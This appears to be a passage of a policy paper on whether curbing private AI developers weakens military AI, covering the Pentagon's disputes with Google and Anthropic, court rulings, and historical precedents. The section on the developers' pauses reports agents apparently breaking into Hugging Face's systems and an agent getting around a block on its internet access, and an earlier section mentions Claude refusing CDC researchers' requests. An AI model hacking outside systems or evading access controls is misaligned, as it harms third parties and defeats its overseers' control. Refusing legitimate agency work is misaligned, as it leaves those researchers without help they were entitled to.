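The paper is mainly about what armies ought to do, so it doesn't show that they depend on companies less than they seem to. If anything, it warns that the dependence is real and growing. But if the paper is right that these models are unreliable for choosing targets, the number of soldiers using them overstates what they add to an army's capability. An army that lost access to newer versions would then lose less than its usage figures suggest, and its targeting might even improve if it went back to narrower systems it could test properly.

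The argument is much weaker for office work and hacking. A clerk can check a memo before sending it, and a programmer can test whether a suspected flaw can be exploited. Because these mistakes are fairly easy to catch, a commercial model can be useful for such work even if nobody should trust it to pick a target.

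## What governments do when a private supplier is restricted

No law has yet stopped a government's AI suppliers from training models. But the Pentagon lost an important supplier in 2018 (Google) and another in 2026 (Anthropic), and had to find a substitute each time. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work in the summer of 2026. These cases are rough tests of how easily a state can replace a restricted company and how willing it is to give up what the company makes.

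### Google leaves Project Maven

After staff protests, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, which ran until March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. The Pentagon therefore had about nine months to find a replacement.

Replacing Google on Project Maven seems to have been fairly easy. Google was only one of several contractors, and it said it was supplying open-source software for recognising objects, which other companies could use too. Anduril, a young weapons company, was working on Maven by early 2019. In December 2019, Business Insider reported that Palantir had taken over work Google had given up.

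Maven then grew substantially. Google's managers had told staff in 2018 that the company's Maven contract was worth $9 million. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion, although that covers several years and a much larger product. NATO bought a version the same year.

Google's refusal didn't visibly reduce military AI activity. It may have slowed Maven somewhat, since Google had some of the world's best researchers in image recognition, but nobody outside the programme can say by how much. The Pentagon wanted the software before Google left and would presumably have kept paying for it if Google had stayed, so Maven's growth isn't evidence that the refusal helped it.

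Google removed its voluntary pledge about weapons from its principles in February 2025, and that December its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was much harder to replace, because the Pentagon had come to rely on its models for classified work. American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's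 leader, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

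In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that legislators had written the existing surveillance laws without AI in mind. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems if it wanted a different supplier.

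Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms.

At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was naming the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts, and the government normally uses it for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The formal decision followed in early March. The Pentagon was barring its contractors from using Claude while still using Claude itself, a contradiction that Anthropic pointed out in court.

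### Seven months to remove Claude

OpenAI announced within hours that it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. That morning its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he shared Anthropic's "red lines", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon was willing to sign a contract with OpenAI that mentioned both of Anthropic's concerns. The main difference between the two companies' positions seems to be that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule.

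The Pentagon could also turn to xAI, which in the week of the ban became the second company, after Anthropic, approved for classified settings. Gizmodo reports that Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also signed contracts in the following months.

Switching tools was slower than signing contracts. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic tools that American forces were using against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The fighting had started the day after Trump's order, so the Pentagon was trying to replace one of its intelligence tools during a war.

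Small contractors could replace Claude much faster than the Pentagon could. Within days of the ban, ten start-ups backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to a CNBC interview reported in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A start-up that uses a chatbot to write code can presumably switch by opening a new account, while the Pentagon had to install and approve each replacement on secret networks.

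Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. He told reporters that the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, Vincent reports. On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The process took just over seven months, about five weeks longer than the government had allowed.

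*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites several people familiar with the Pentagon's work who said staff were still using Claude the week before the October statement, including in operations against Iran. They said analysts used it within Maven to sort large amounts of information and identify possible targets. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim about Maven, unless some teams kept Claude after the main system had changed. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models were "not just plug and play".

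It's also unclear whether the change made the military worse at its work. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, told CBS it hadn't hampered operations. Michael said the transition had "been great". But Michael had helped run the dispute and Sankar sells the platform, so both had reason to describe it favourably. A former senior defence official told the BBC that people had been concerned about the move to OpenAI and other tools. None of the three published a comparison of how well the models performed.

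Still, there is no sign that the Pentagon used less AI overall while it was removing Claude. American forces used AI to fight a war throughout that period, and some military departments adopted more of OpenAI's tools. The loss of Anthropic hardly affected military AI activity, if that means how much the military uses AI.

### The model that agencies kept

The National Security Agency was much less willing to give up Mythos, Anthropic's best hacking model, and kept using it despite the ban. In May, Michael told CNBC that the government was handling Mythos as "a separate national security moment". The Pentagon thus treated its interest in Mythos as separate from its break with Anthropic, which let it pursue both.

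In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the biggest contractors, telling them to remove all Anthropic products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month they learned that they could ignore the instruction for now, according to the New York Times article *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The article presents the reversal as one of many contradictions in the government's approach and doesn't say who asked for it. The reversal may have had more to do with how long the removal would take than with how good Claude was.

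In October a Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", without mentioning any exception, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Taken literally, this would include the NSA's use of Mythos, since the NSA is part of the department. But when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said "Not for sort of war activities" and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This narrower denial is consistent with the NSA using Mythos to find and patch flaws, though he didn't say whether it still does.

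These events suggest that a military gives up a supplier easily when the next best one is nearly as good, but resists when it is much worse. The Pentagon had several models of roughly similar quality for reading reports and writing briefs, and it replaced one with another in months during a war. But one model was apparently much better than the rest at hacking, and the agency that needed it found a way to keep it despite an order from the president.

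### What the courts decided

In March, Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the government's words and actions didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. For example, Pentagon officials kept negotiating right after the ban and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

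The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case over the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

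The two courts reached opposite results largely because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a system, while the law in the appeals case covers the risk that "any person" will, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals court therefore didn't require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic meant harm. The majority thought the Pentagon's worry was reasonable because Claude had refused requests from researchers at one agency and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the "any person" law also required a malicious motive.

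Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are weak evidence of a military risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open at the end of November.

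Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins in court. The outcome matters less for what the Pentagon itself uses. Judge Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't require Hegseth to buy Claude.

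### The developers' own pauses

The companies' own pauses in 2026 resemble a restriction on training more than either dispute does, though they were short and partial. OpenAI found in July that a large group of its agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

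OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in training got around a block on its internet access. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Inference with tool use means running a finished model that can operate other software, as a military agent does. If the pause had applied to customers, soldiers could have lost access to agents they were already using.

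There is no public evidence that they did, or that any of the pauses changed what armed forces could use. ChatGPT Mil became available on GenAI.mil at the end of August, within days of OpenAI restarting its largest training run. About ten days after OpenAI declared its broadest pause, the Pentagon announced that it had finished replacing Anthropic, partly with OpenAI. A change on classified networks might never become public, but a training delay of a few weeks would be hard to notice anyway in an organisation that needed seven months to change suppliers.

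Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the decision most likely to affect the military. The Pentagon's 30-day target for installing new models would not apply to a model that OpenAI kept from the public, so the military would get it only if OpenAI supplied it separately.

### What the state can force companies to do

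A government that loses a supplier can also try to compel it. On 24 February Hegseth made an alternative threat to Anthropic, to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. He would have declared Anthropic essential to national security and made it supply Claude without its two restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that this contradicted the designation, which treated Anthropic as a threat to national security.

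Hegseth didn't carry out the threat, and it's unclear whether the law would have allowed it. The law plainly lets the government require a company to fill government orders first, but it may not let the government force a company to sell on terms the company rejects or to retrain a model to refuse less often. Claude Gov might not have needed much retraining, since the limits were in the contract, but Anthropic's general safety training could have made the model refuse some requests.

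The Defense Production Act would also help little during a general halt. The government could use it to get the army a copy of the best existing model, but not to obtain research that nobody had done. If Congress capped training, the president probably couldn't use the act to order a company to exceed the cap.

In October Michael threatened to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls can stop a company from selling abroad and keep its foreign employees from accessing its technology. The brief ban in June on foreign citizens using Mythos shows how disruptive such restrictions could be.

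Tabarrok's view fits this threat better than most of the proposed laws. Export controls would restrict a company's commercial business while leaving American soldiers free to use its models, and their stated purpose is to make companies cooperate with the government. A company that gives in might offer the Pentagon more than it otherwise would. If the company refused and the government carried out the threat, the company would lose foreign revenue and perhaps some of its researchers, which could make the Pentagon's next model worse.

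Michael also belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in the autumn. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The group therefore includes officials from two parts of the government that use frontier models heavily, who presumably want to keep access to them. It's too early to say whether the group will do much, and Michael hasn't yet carried out his threat.

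### Models the state trains itself

The third way to replace a company is for the state to train its own frontier model. No government has publicly announced that its armed forces are doing this. When a Pentagon official said in March that the department was developing alternatives to Anthropic's tools, he meant that it was installing other companies' language models.

The American project closest to a government-built alternative to Claude or ChatGPT is probably the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and train AI models for research. The department also designs and maintains nuclear weapons, so some of this work could have military uses. But AI and chip companies are helping to build the platform as partners, and the models are meant for science rather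 than general use.

Public institutions can train a large model, though not one at the frontier. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model that anyone can download. It is a respectable model, but leading companies had released stronger ones long before. An army that had lost all access to commercial models could train a similar one, some years behind the leading companies.

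These disputes have so far produced no example of restriction pushing AI development into the state, though the secure data centres and chips that the Pentagon has requested for 2027 could change that. The lack of an example counts only slightly against the prediction that this will happen, because with OpenAI, Google and xAI all willing to sell, the Pentagon had no reason to build its own model when Anthropic refused.

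### Losing one supplier and losing all of them

An army that loses one AI supplier can buy from the next best, so its loss is the gap between the two, plus the cost of switching. To take invented numbers, suppose the best model is four months ahead of its nearest rival and the army adopts new models as soon as they appear. If the army loses access to the best model, it falls back four months and then improves at the old rate. If a law instead slows every company by 40%, the army loses almost five months in the first year and more than 14 months over three years. In this example, the general restriction sets the army back less for the first ten months and more after that.

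Another reason a cap on training would be milder at first is that most designs for a pause would let everyone keep running finished models, while the ban on Anthropic took away a model that people were using. Under such a pause, the NSA could have kept using Mythos without asking for an exception, but it would have lost access to Mythos's successor and to any new models that rival companies built to compete with it.

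The 2026 dispute is also weak evidence about research, because Anthropic's refusal didn't restrict any. The company kept training models and selling them to everyone else. It claims that the Pentagon's actions cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but its stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum any company has ever raised that way, Adevărul reports. In the supply argument's terms, commercial progress was hardly reduced, so the military had almost nothing to make up for except the trouble of switching suppliers.

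A company's refusal also differs politically from a law. Hegseth saw Anthropic's terms as a private firm's attempt to hold a veto over the armed forces, and he had strong reason to show that he could do without the company. If Congress passed a pause, the Pentagon would have to obey it or ask for an exemption. The NSA obtained an exception from a ban that the president had announced, so it would probably ask for one from a pause too, and Congress might find it hard to refuse during a war. An exemption would help the Pentagon only if it also let a company or a government laboratory train new models, which is much more than the NSA needed to keep Mythos.

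## What happened with earlier technologies

Governments have restricted civilian work on several earlier technologies that their armed forces wanted. If the supply argument is right, the armed forces should have lost very little when knowledge and production flowed mainly from the state to industry at the time the restriction began. If they flowed mainly from industry to the state, the armed forces should have ended up worse equipped than they would otherwise have been, perhaps after a delay.

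### Nuclear weapons came before nuclear power

In Tabarrok's example, nuclear technology, the military program came before both private industry and the law restricting it. The US Army's Manhattan Project built the first bombs in 1945, when no country had a civilian nuclear industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel, and private companies couldn't own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. By the end of 1953, the United States had more than 1,100 warheads.

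The weapons programme relied on almost no technology from independent private developers, so the 1946 Act couldn't deprive it of what it needed. Private firms did help to make the bombs, but they worked under government contract, which the Act allowed. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford during the war, and General Electric took it over in 1946. Industry then learned from the military. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, used a reactor that came out of the Navy's propulsion programme.

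The example fits Tabarrok's relative claim well, because weapons and submarines were years ahead of civilian power stations, but it gives no sign that restricting civilian use led governments to build more weapons. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that American nuclear power capacity has been essentially flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules. Over the same period the US stockpile did not grow but instead fell from about 21,000 warheads to fewer than 4,000. The beginning and end of the Cold War explain most of the earlier build-up and this later fall. In Germany, a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out, and the country has not started a weapons programme since.

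The American nuclear arsenal later came to rely on a power station for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. Tritium decays by about 5% a year, so warheads need fresh supplies. The government shut down its last tritium-producing reactor in 1988, and since 2003 it has made tritium in a power reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee. A federal corporation owns Watts Bar, so the arsenal doesn't depend on a private company for tritium. But a rule that closed every American nuclear power station would now affect the arsenal, which wasn't the case in 1946.

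### Civilian suppliers and later weapons programmes

Late adopters of nuclear technology often learned about it from civilian suppliers abroad. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Fuhrmann (2009) argued in *Spreading Temptation* that such cases form a pattern. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. He thought even training scientists raised the risk, because it gives a country people with the necessary skills.

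In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann counted the agreements each country had received by each year. He then used a Cox model to estimate how each factor changes the chance that a country without a weapons programme will start one. Each extra agreement raised that chance by 11% or 12%, depending on whose list of weapons programmes he used. Argentina's total rose from 15 agreements in 1968 to 23 in 1978. Fuhrmann puts the resulting rise in its risk at 88%, which he gets by adding eight increases of 11%. Increases in a Cox model multiply, so about 130% would be more accurate.

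Other factors mattered much more than a single agreement. Having a long-standing rival raised the chance by 751% or 868%, and having an industrial base raised it by 236% or 325%. The estimate for agreements also depends heavily on which other factors the model includes. Each agreement raises the chance by less than 2% when the model includes no other factors, and by 11% only after Fuhrmann adjusts for wealth, industry, rivalry and other differences. The adjustment may be reasonable, since countries such as Belgium signed many agreements and had little need for a bomb.

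A more serious problem is that some countries may have sought civilian help because they already wanted weapons. Fuhrmann found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology, and that suppliers favoured their allies and countries that shared an enemy with them. His model accounts for known rivalries and disputes, but it can't account for leaders' private intentions.

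Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig had argued elsewhere that a few sensitive transfers, such as help with building a uranium enrichment plant, were important in explaining which countries acquired the bomb. When Fuhrmann accounted for these transfers and for membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, his estimate fell to about 9% per agreement.

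Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tested the narrower claim that having nuclear power reactors makes countries more likely to seek weapons. In his data for 1954 to 2000, countries with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. After he controlled for wealth and industry, the odds were only 1.4 times as high, and the difference was not statistically significant. An industrial base multiplied the odds by 7.24. In seven of his nine models, reactors were associated with a lower chance of starting a weapons programme.

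Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for a powerful test. His percentages imply that four programmes started in 780 country-years with a reactor and 11 in 5,418 without one. A rough calculation from those counts, without adjusting for other factors, is consistent with reactors doing anything from slightly lowering the odds of starting a programme to multiplying them by eight.

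Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because training and research may help a weapons programme while commercial power stations add little. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, a type Miller deliberately excludes, and more than 20 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor.

Miller explains his result mostly by politics. Foreign intelligence agencies can watch a nuclear power programme more easily than a secret laboratory, and sanctions can cut off the programme's fuel. Governments created many of these obstacles because they feared that civilian reactors would spread weapons. The weak correlation may therefore partly reflect governments' success in restricting civilian technology, and it doesn't show that the technology was useless to armies.

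India's test prompted much of this restriction. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, reports that the test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, and helped bring about a stricter American export law in 1978. Miller also describes American efforts in the 1970s to stop the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In every case the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking the sale or adding safeguards, which made a bomb harder to build. This is good evidence for the supply argument, although it concerns foreign weapons programmes and unusually sensitive equipment.

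The restrictions did not always work. Pakistan built a bomb using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European enrichment company. After Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly acquired enrichment technology. Miller writes that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme. The air raid was not regulation, but Iraq's response shows how a state that loses a civilian route can put more effort into a military one.

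### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded, and began to relax them before the end of the decade.

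Meanwhile the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme. Around the time of the pause it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Some of them genetically engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, one of the dangers that had worried Berg's group.

The civilian pause can't have caused the Soviet military expansion, because Soviet leaders had already decided to expand the programme before Berg's letter appeared. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded them in the early 1970s that molecular biology could produce new weapons and that the West was ahead in it.

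The pause probably didn't slow the Soviet programme much either. Soviet weapons scientists read Western journals, so the military did learn from civilian science. But the pause held up only some experiments, and only for seven months, while Biopreparat needed years to hire staff and build laboratories. The later rules made experiments more cumbersome but didn't stop the field. Because these restrictions barely slowed civilian science, even a military that depended heavily on it would have lost little.

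The Soviet Union's earlier suppression of genetics seems to have harmed its weapons programme more. From 1948 until the mid-1960s, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with support from Stalin and then Khrushchev, kept most genetics out of Soviet research and teaching. When the military later wanted genetically engineered weapons, it had to build a field the country had largely missed. Ovchinnikov seems to have wanted military money partly to revive Soviet biology. This supports the supply argument, but suppressing most of a science for about 16 years is far harsher than briefly pausing some experiments.

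The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, five years before the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. It didn't revive the programme when civilian biologists came under new rules, so nothing in the American case suggests that the work moved into government.

### Small drones

Small drones are more like frontier AI, because the military benefited from commercial progress in cheap batteries, cameras, motion sensors and chips. In 2007 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made clear that flying a drone for business required its permission, which it gave to hardly any companies until 2014. General rules for commercial flights took effect in August 2016. By then the Chinese company DJI had most of the world market for small civilian drones, and 3D Robotics, its best-known American competitor, was giving up making drones.

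The FAA's limits on commercial drone flights didn't apply to the American military, which urgently needed drones for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2012 it had about 7,500, most of them hand-launched Ravens from the defence contractor AeroVironment. During those years soldiers could use drones freely while American farmers and builders mostly couldn't, which fits Tabarrok's relative claim.

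The shortage became obvious about a decade later. The war in Ukraine showed that an army could use huge numbers of cheap drones, and few American companies could make that many. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of drones and other autonomous systems within two years. In July 2025 Hegseth still complained that American units lacked the small drones that modern battlefields require.

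The FAA is probably partly to blame. Its ban may have left American drone manufacturers without business customers, causing them to fail and leaving the Army with nobody to buy from. Amazon, for example, tested delivery drones in Canada in 2015 after complaining about slow American approval. A company that had been able to sell drones to farmers in 2010 might have survived long enough to supply the Army.

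But the FAA restricted flights, not manufacturing. Hobbyists, who bought many of the early small drones, could fly them without special permission, and DJI sold to Americans under the same rules as its competitors. France permitted commercial drone flights in 2012, four years before the United States adopted general rules for them, yet France's main drone manufacturer, Parrot, also lost to DJI and announced large job cuts in January 2017. DJI was based in Shenzhen, near many electronics suppliers, and could cut prices faster than Parrot or 3D Robotics.

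The US government's purchasing rules also caused part of the shortage. The Army told its units to stop using DJI drones in 2017, and a law passed in 2019 barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese ones. Both decisions had reasonable security grounds, but they denied American soldiers drones that Ukrainian soldiers have used in large numbers. The Pentagon also ordered few cheap drones before it saw how Ukraine used them, so companies had little reason to build factories to supply it. The FAA's rules probably explain only a small part of the shortage.

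### Satellites and encryption

American export rules of the 1990s limited what companies could sell abroad but left them free to do research and sell at home. They are a useful precedent for the export controls that Emil Michael threatened to use against AI companies.

In 1998, after American satellite companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress put commercial satellites back on the list of munitions. From March 1999, companies needed a State Department licence to export a satellite or to share detailed technical data with a foreign customer. By most industry counts, American companies' share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from well over half in the mid-1990s to well under half in the mid-2000s. The European manufacturer Alcatel advertised its satellites as free of controlled American parts, and customers could launch them on Chinese rockets.

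The rules weren't the only cause. The telecoms crash after 2000 reduced orders for everyone, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, American space companies attributed roughly $1 billion to $2 billion of lost sales between 2009 and 2012 to export controls. That is at most about $500 million a year in an industry whose largest customer is the US government, and the companies reporting the losses wanted looser rules.

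There is no clear sign that the Pentagon got worse satellites as a result. It could still buy from the same American companies, and it paid to develop many military satellites itself. Small parts suppliers were more vulnerable, because fewer foreign sales meant spreading their fixed costs over fewer orders. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments recommended looser controls, partly to strengthen the industry the military relied on, and most commercial satellites left the munitions list in 2014. Nobody seems to have measured how much the rules reduced military capability.

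The United States restricted encryption exports to help the National Security Agency read foreign communications. For much of the 1990s, American companies generally needed special permission to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger computers, and the NSA could presumably do it much faster.

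These rules also cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year, according to a 1996 estimate by the National Research Council. Foreign customers could buy elsewhere. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

The NSA lost little from weaker encryption in commercial exports, because it designed its own ciphers for the most sensitive American communications. Government researchers had also been ahead of those outside government. For example, British intelligence secretly invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics published the idea. This is probably the clearest case of Tabarrok's relative claim, since the export rules left foreign users less secure without weakening the agency that wanted to spy on them.

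That advantage became less useful over time. Many websites kept supporting the weak export keys long after the rules had gone, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could exploit these keys to impersonate some of the sites, including the NSA's own. The government had also come to rely more on public research. It adopted a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers as its standard in 2001 and approved it for top-secret information in 2003. So the flow of technology between government and outside researchers can reverse within a generation, and a rule that doesn't affect an army today might seriously hinder it later.

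### How the precedents compare with AI

| Case | Main direction of flow | Restriction | Military result | Strength of causal evidence | Likeness to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear technology, 1946–54 | State to industry | Ban on private reactors | Arsenal grew quickly | Weak: the Cold War explains most of the growth | Low: weapons came first |
| Nuclear exports from the 1970s | Civilian suppliers to foreign states | Limits on sensitive sales | Some programmes became harder, others continued in secret | Moderate | Medium: commercial knowledge mattered, but the armies were foreign |
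| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Civilian science to state | Short pause, then safety rules | Soviet programme kept growing | Strong that the pause didn't cause the growth, weak on whether it slowed it | Medium: like a brief pause in training |
| Soviet genetics, 1948 to mid-1960s | Civilian science to state | Suppression of most of the field | Later weapons work started from a weak base | Moderate | Low: the suppression was extreme |
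| Small drones, 2007–16 | Industry to state | Limits on commercial flights | Early growth, then a shortage | Weak | High in direction of flow, low in type of restriction |
| Satellites, 1999–2014 | Both ways | Export licences | No clear change | Moderate for lost sales, very weak for capability | Medium: like export controls on AI |
| Encryption in the 1990s | State ahead, later industry to state | Limits on exported keys | Easier spying for a time | Moderate | Medium: like export controls on AI |

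The early nuclear arms race and the Soviet biological weapons programme fit the view that governments make decisions about military work and civilian rules separately, because both governments expanded military work for reasons largely unrelated to civilian rules. Nuclear exports and Soviet genetics support the supply argument. Encryption and early nuclear technology fit Tabarrok's relative claim, but only Iraq after 1981 comes close to showing that losing civilian technology can increase military work in absolute terms.

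None of these precedents settles the question, because none involved a government stopping domestic companies from doing research that its own army relied on heavily. The 1946 Act restricted an industry that barely existed, the export rules left domestic research alone, and the FAA limited flights, not research. A cap on frontier training would restrict the research itself, at a time when American forces get nearly all their language models from companies. Drones are the closest precedent in that the technology also moved from companies to the military. The harm to the military took about ten years to become obvious, partly because the Pentagon hadn't wanted large numbers of cheap drones until it saw another army use them.

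## Whether rival states take up the slack

An American law that halted OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's leading AI developers. If the law slowed the US military's AI work but not China's, the world's militaries might together have nearly as much AI as they would have had without it. The US government might then build more military AI in response to a stronger rival.

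Pentagon officials who call a slowdown unilateral disarmament are making the first half of this argument, as politicians and companies often do. Abiri quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces. A month later, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

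The second half, about provoking more military AI at home, needs more support than it usually gets. By the supply argument's formula, an army that had got 30% of its progress from companies could keep its old pace through a complete halt to private development if the state raised its own effort by 43%. Fear of China could plausibly prompt that increase. An army that had got 90% from companies would need the state to make ten times its previous effort. Its government would be more likely to repeal the halt, or exempt companies with military contracts, than to wait for its own laboratories to grow tenfold.

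A country's progress can also alarm its rivals. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) describes Chinese military thinkers' interest in the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, over the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had no military purpose. If commercial breakthroughs in one country encourage military programmes in another, slowing commercial progress removes some of that encouragement. But China's army now has many other reasons to want AI, so this effect is probably small.

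### Learning from the leader

Mathers's point about basic science also applies across borders. Chinese developers build on research that American companies published. For example, nearly all language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers described in 2017. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

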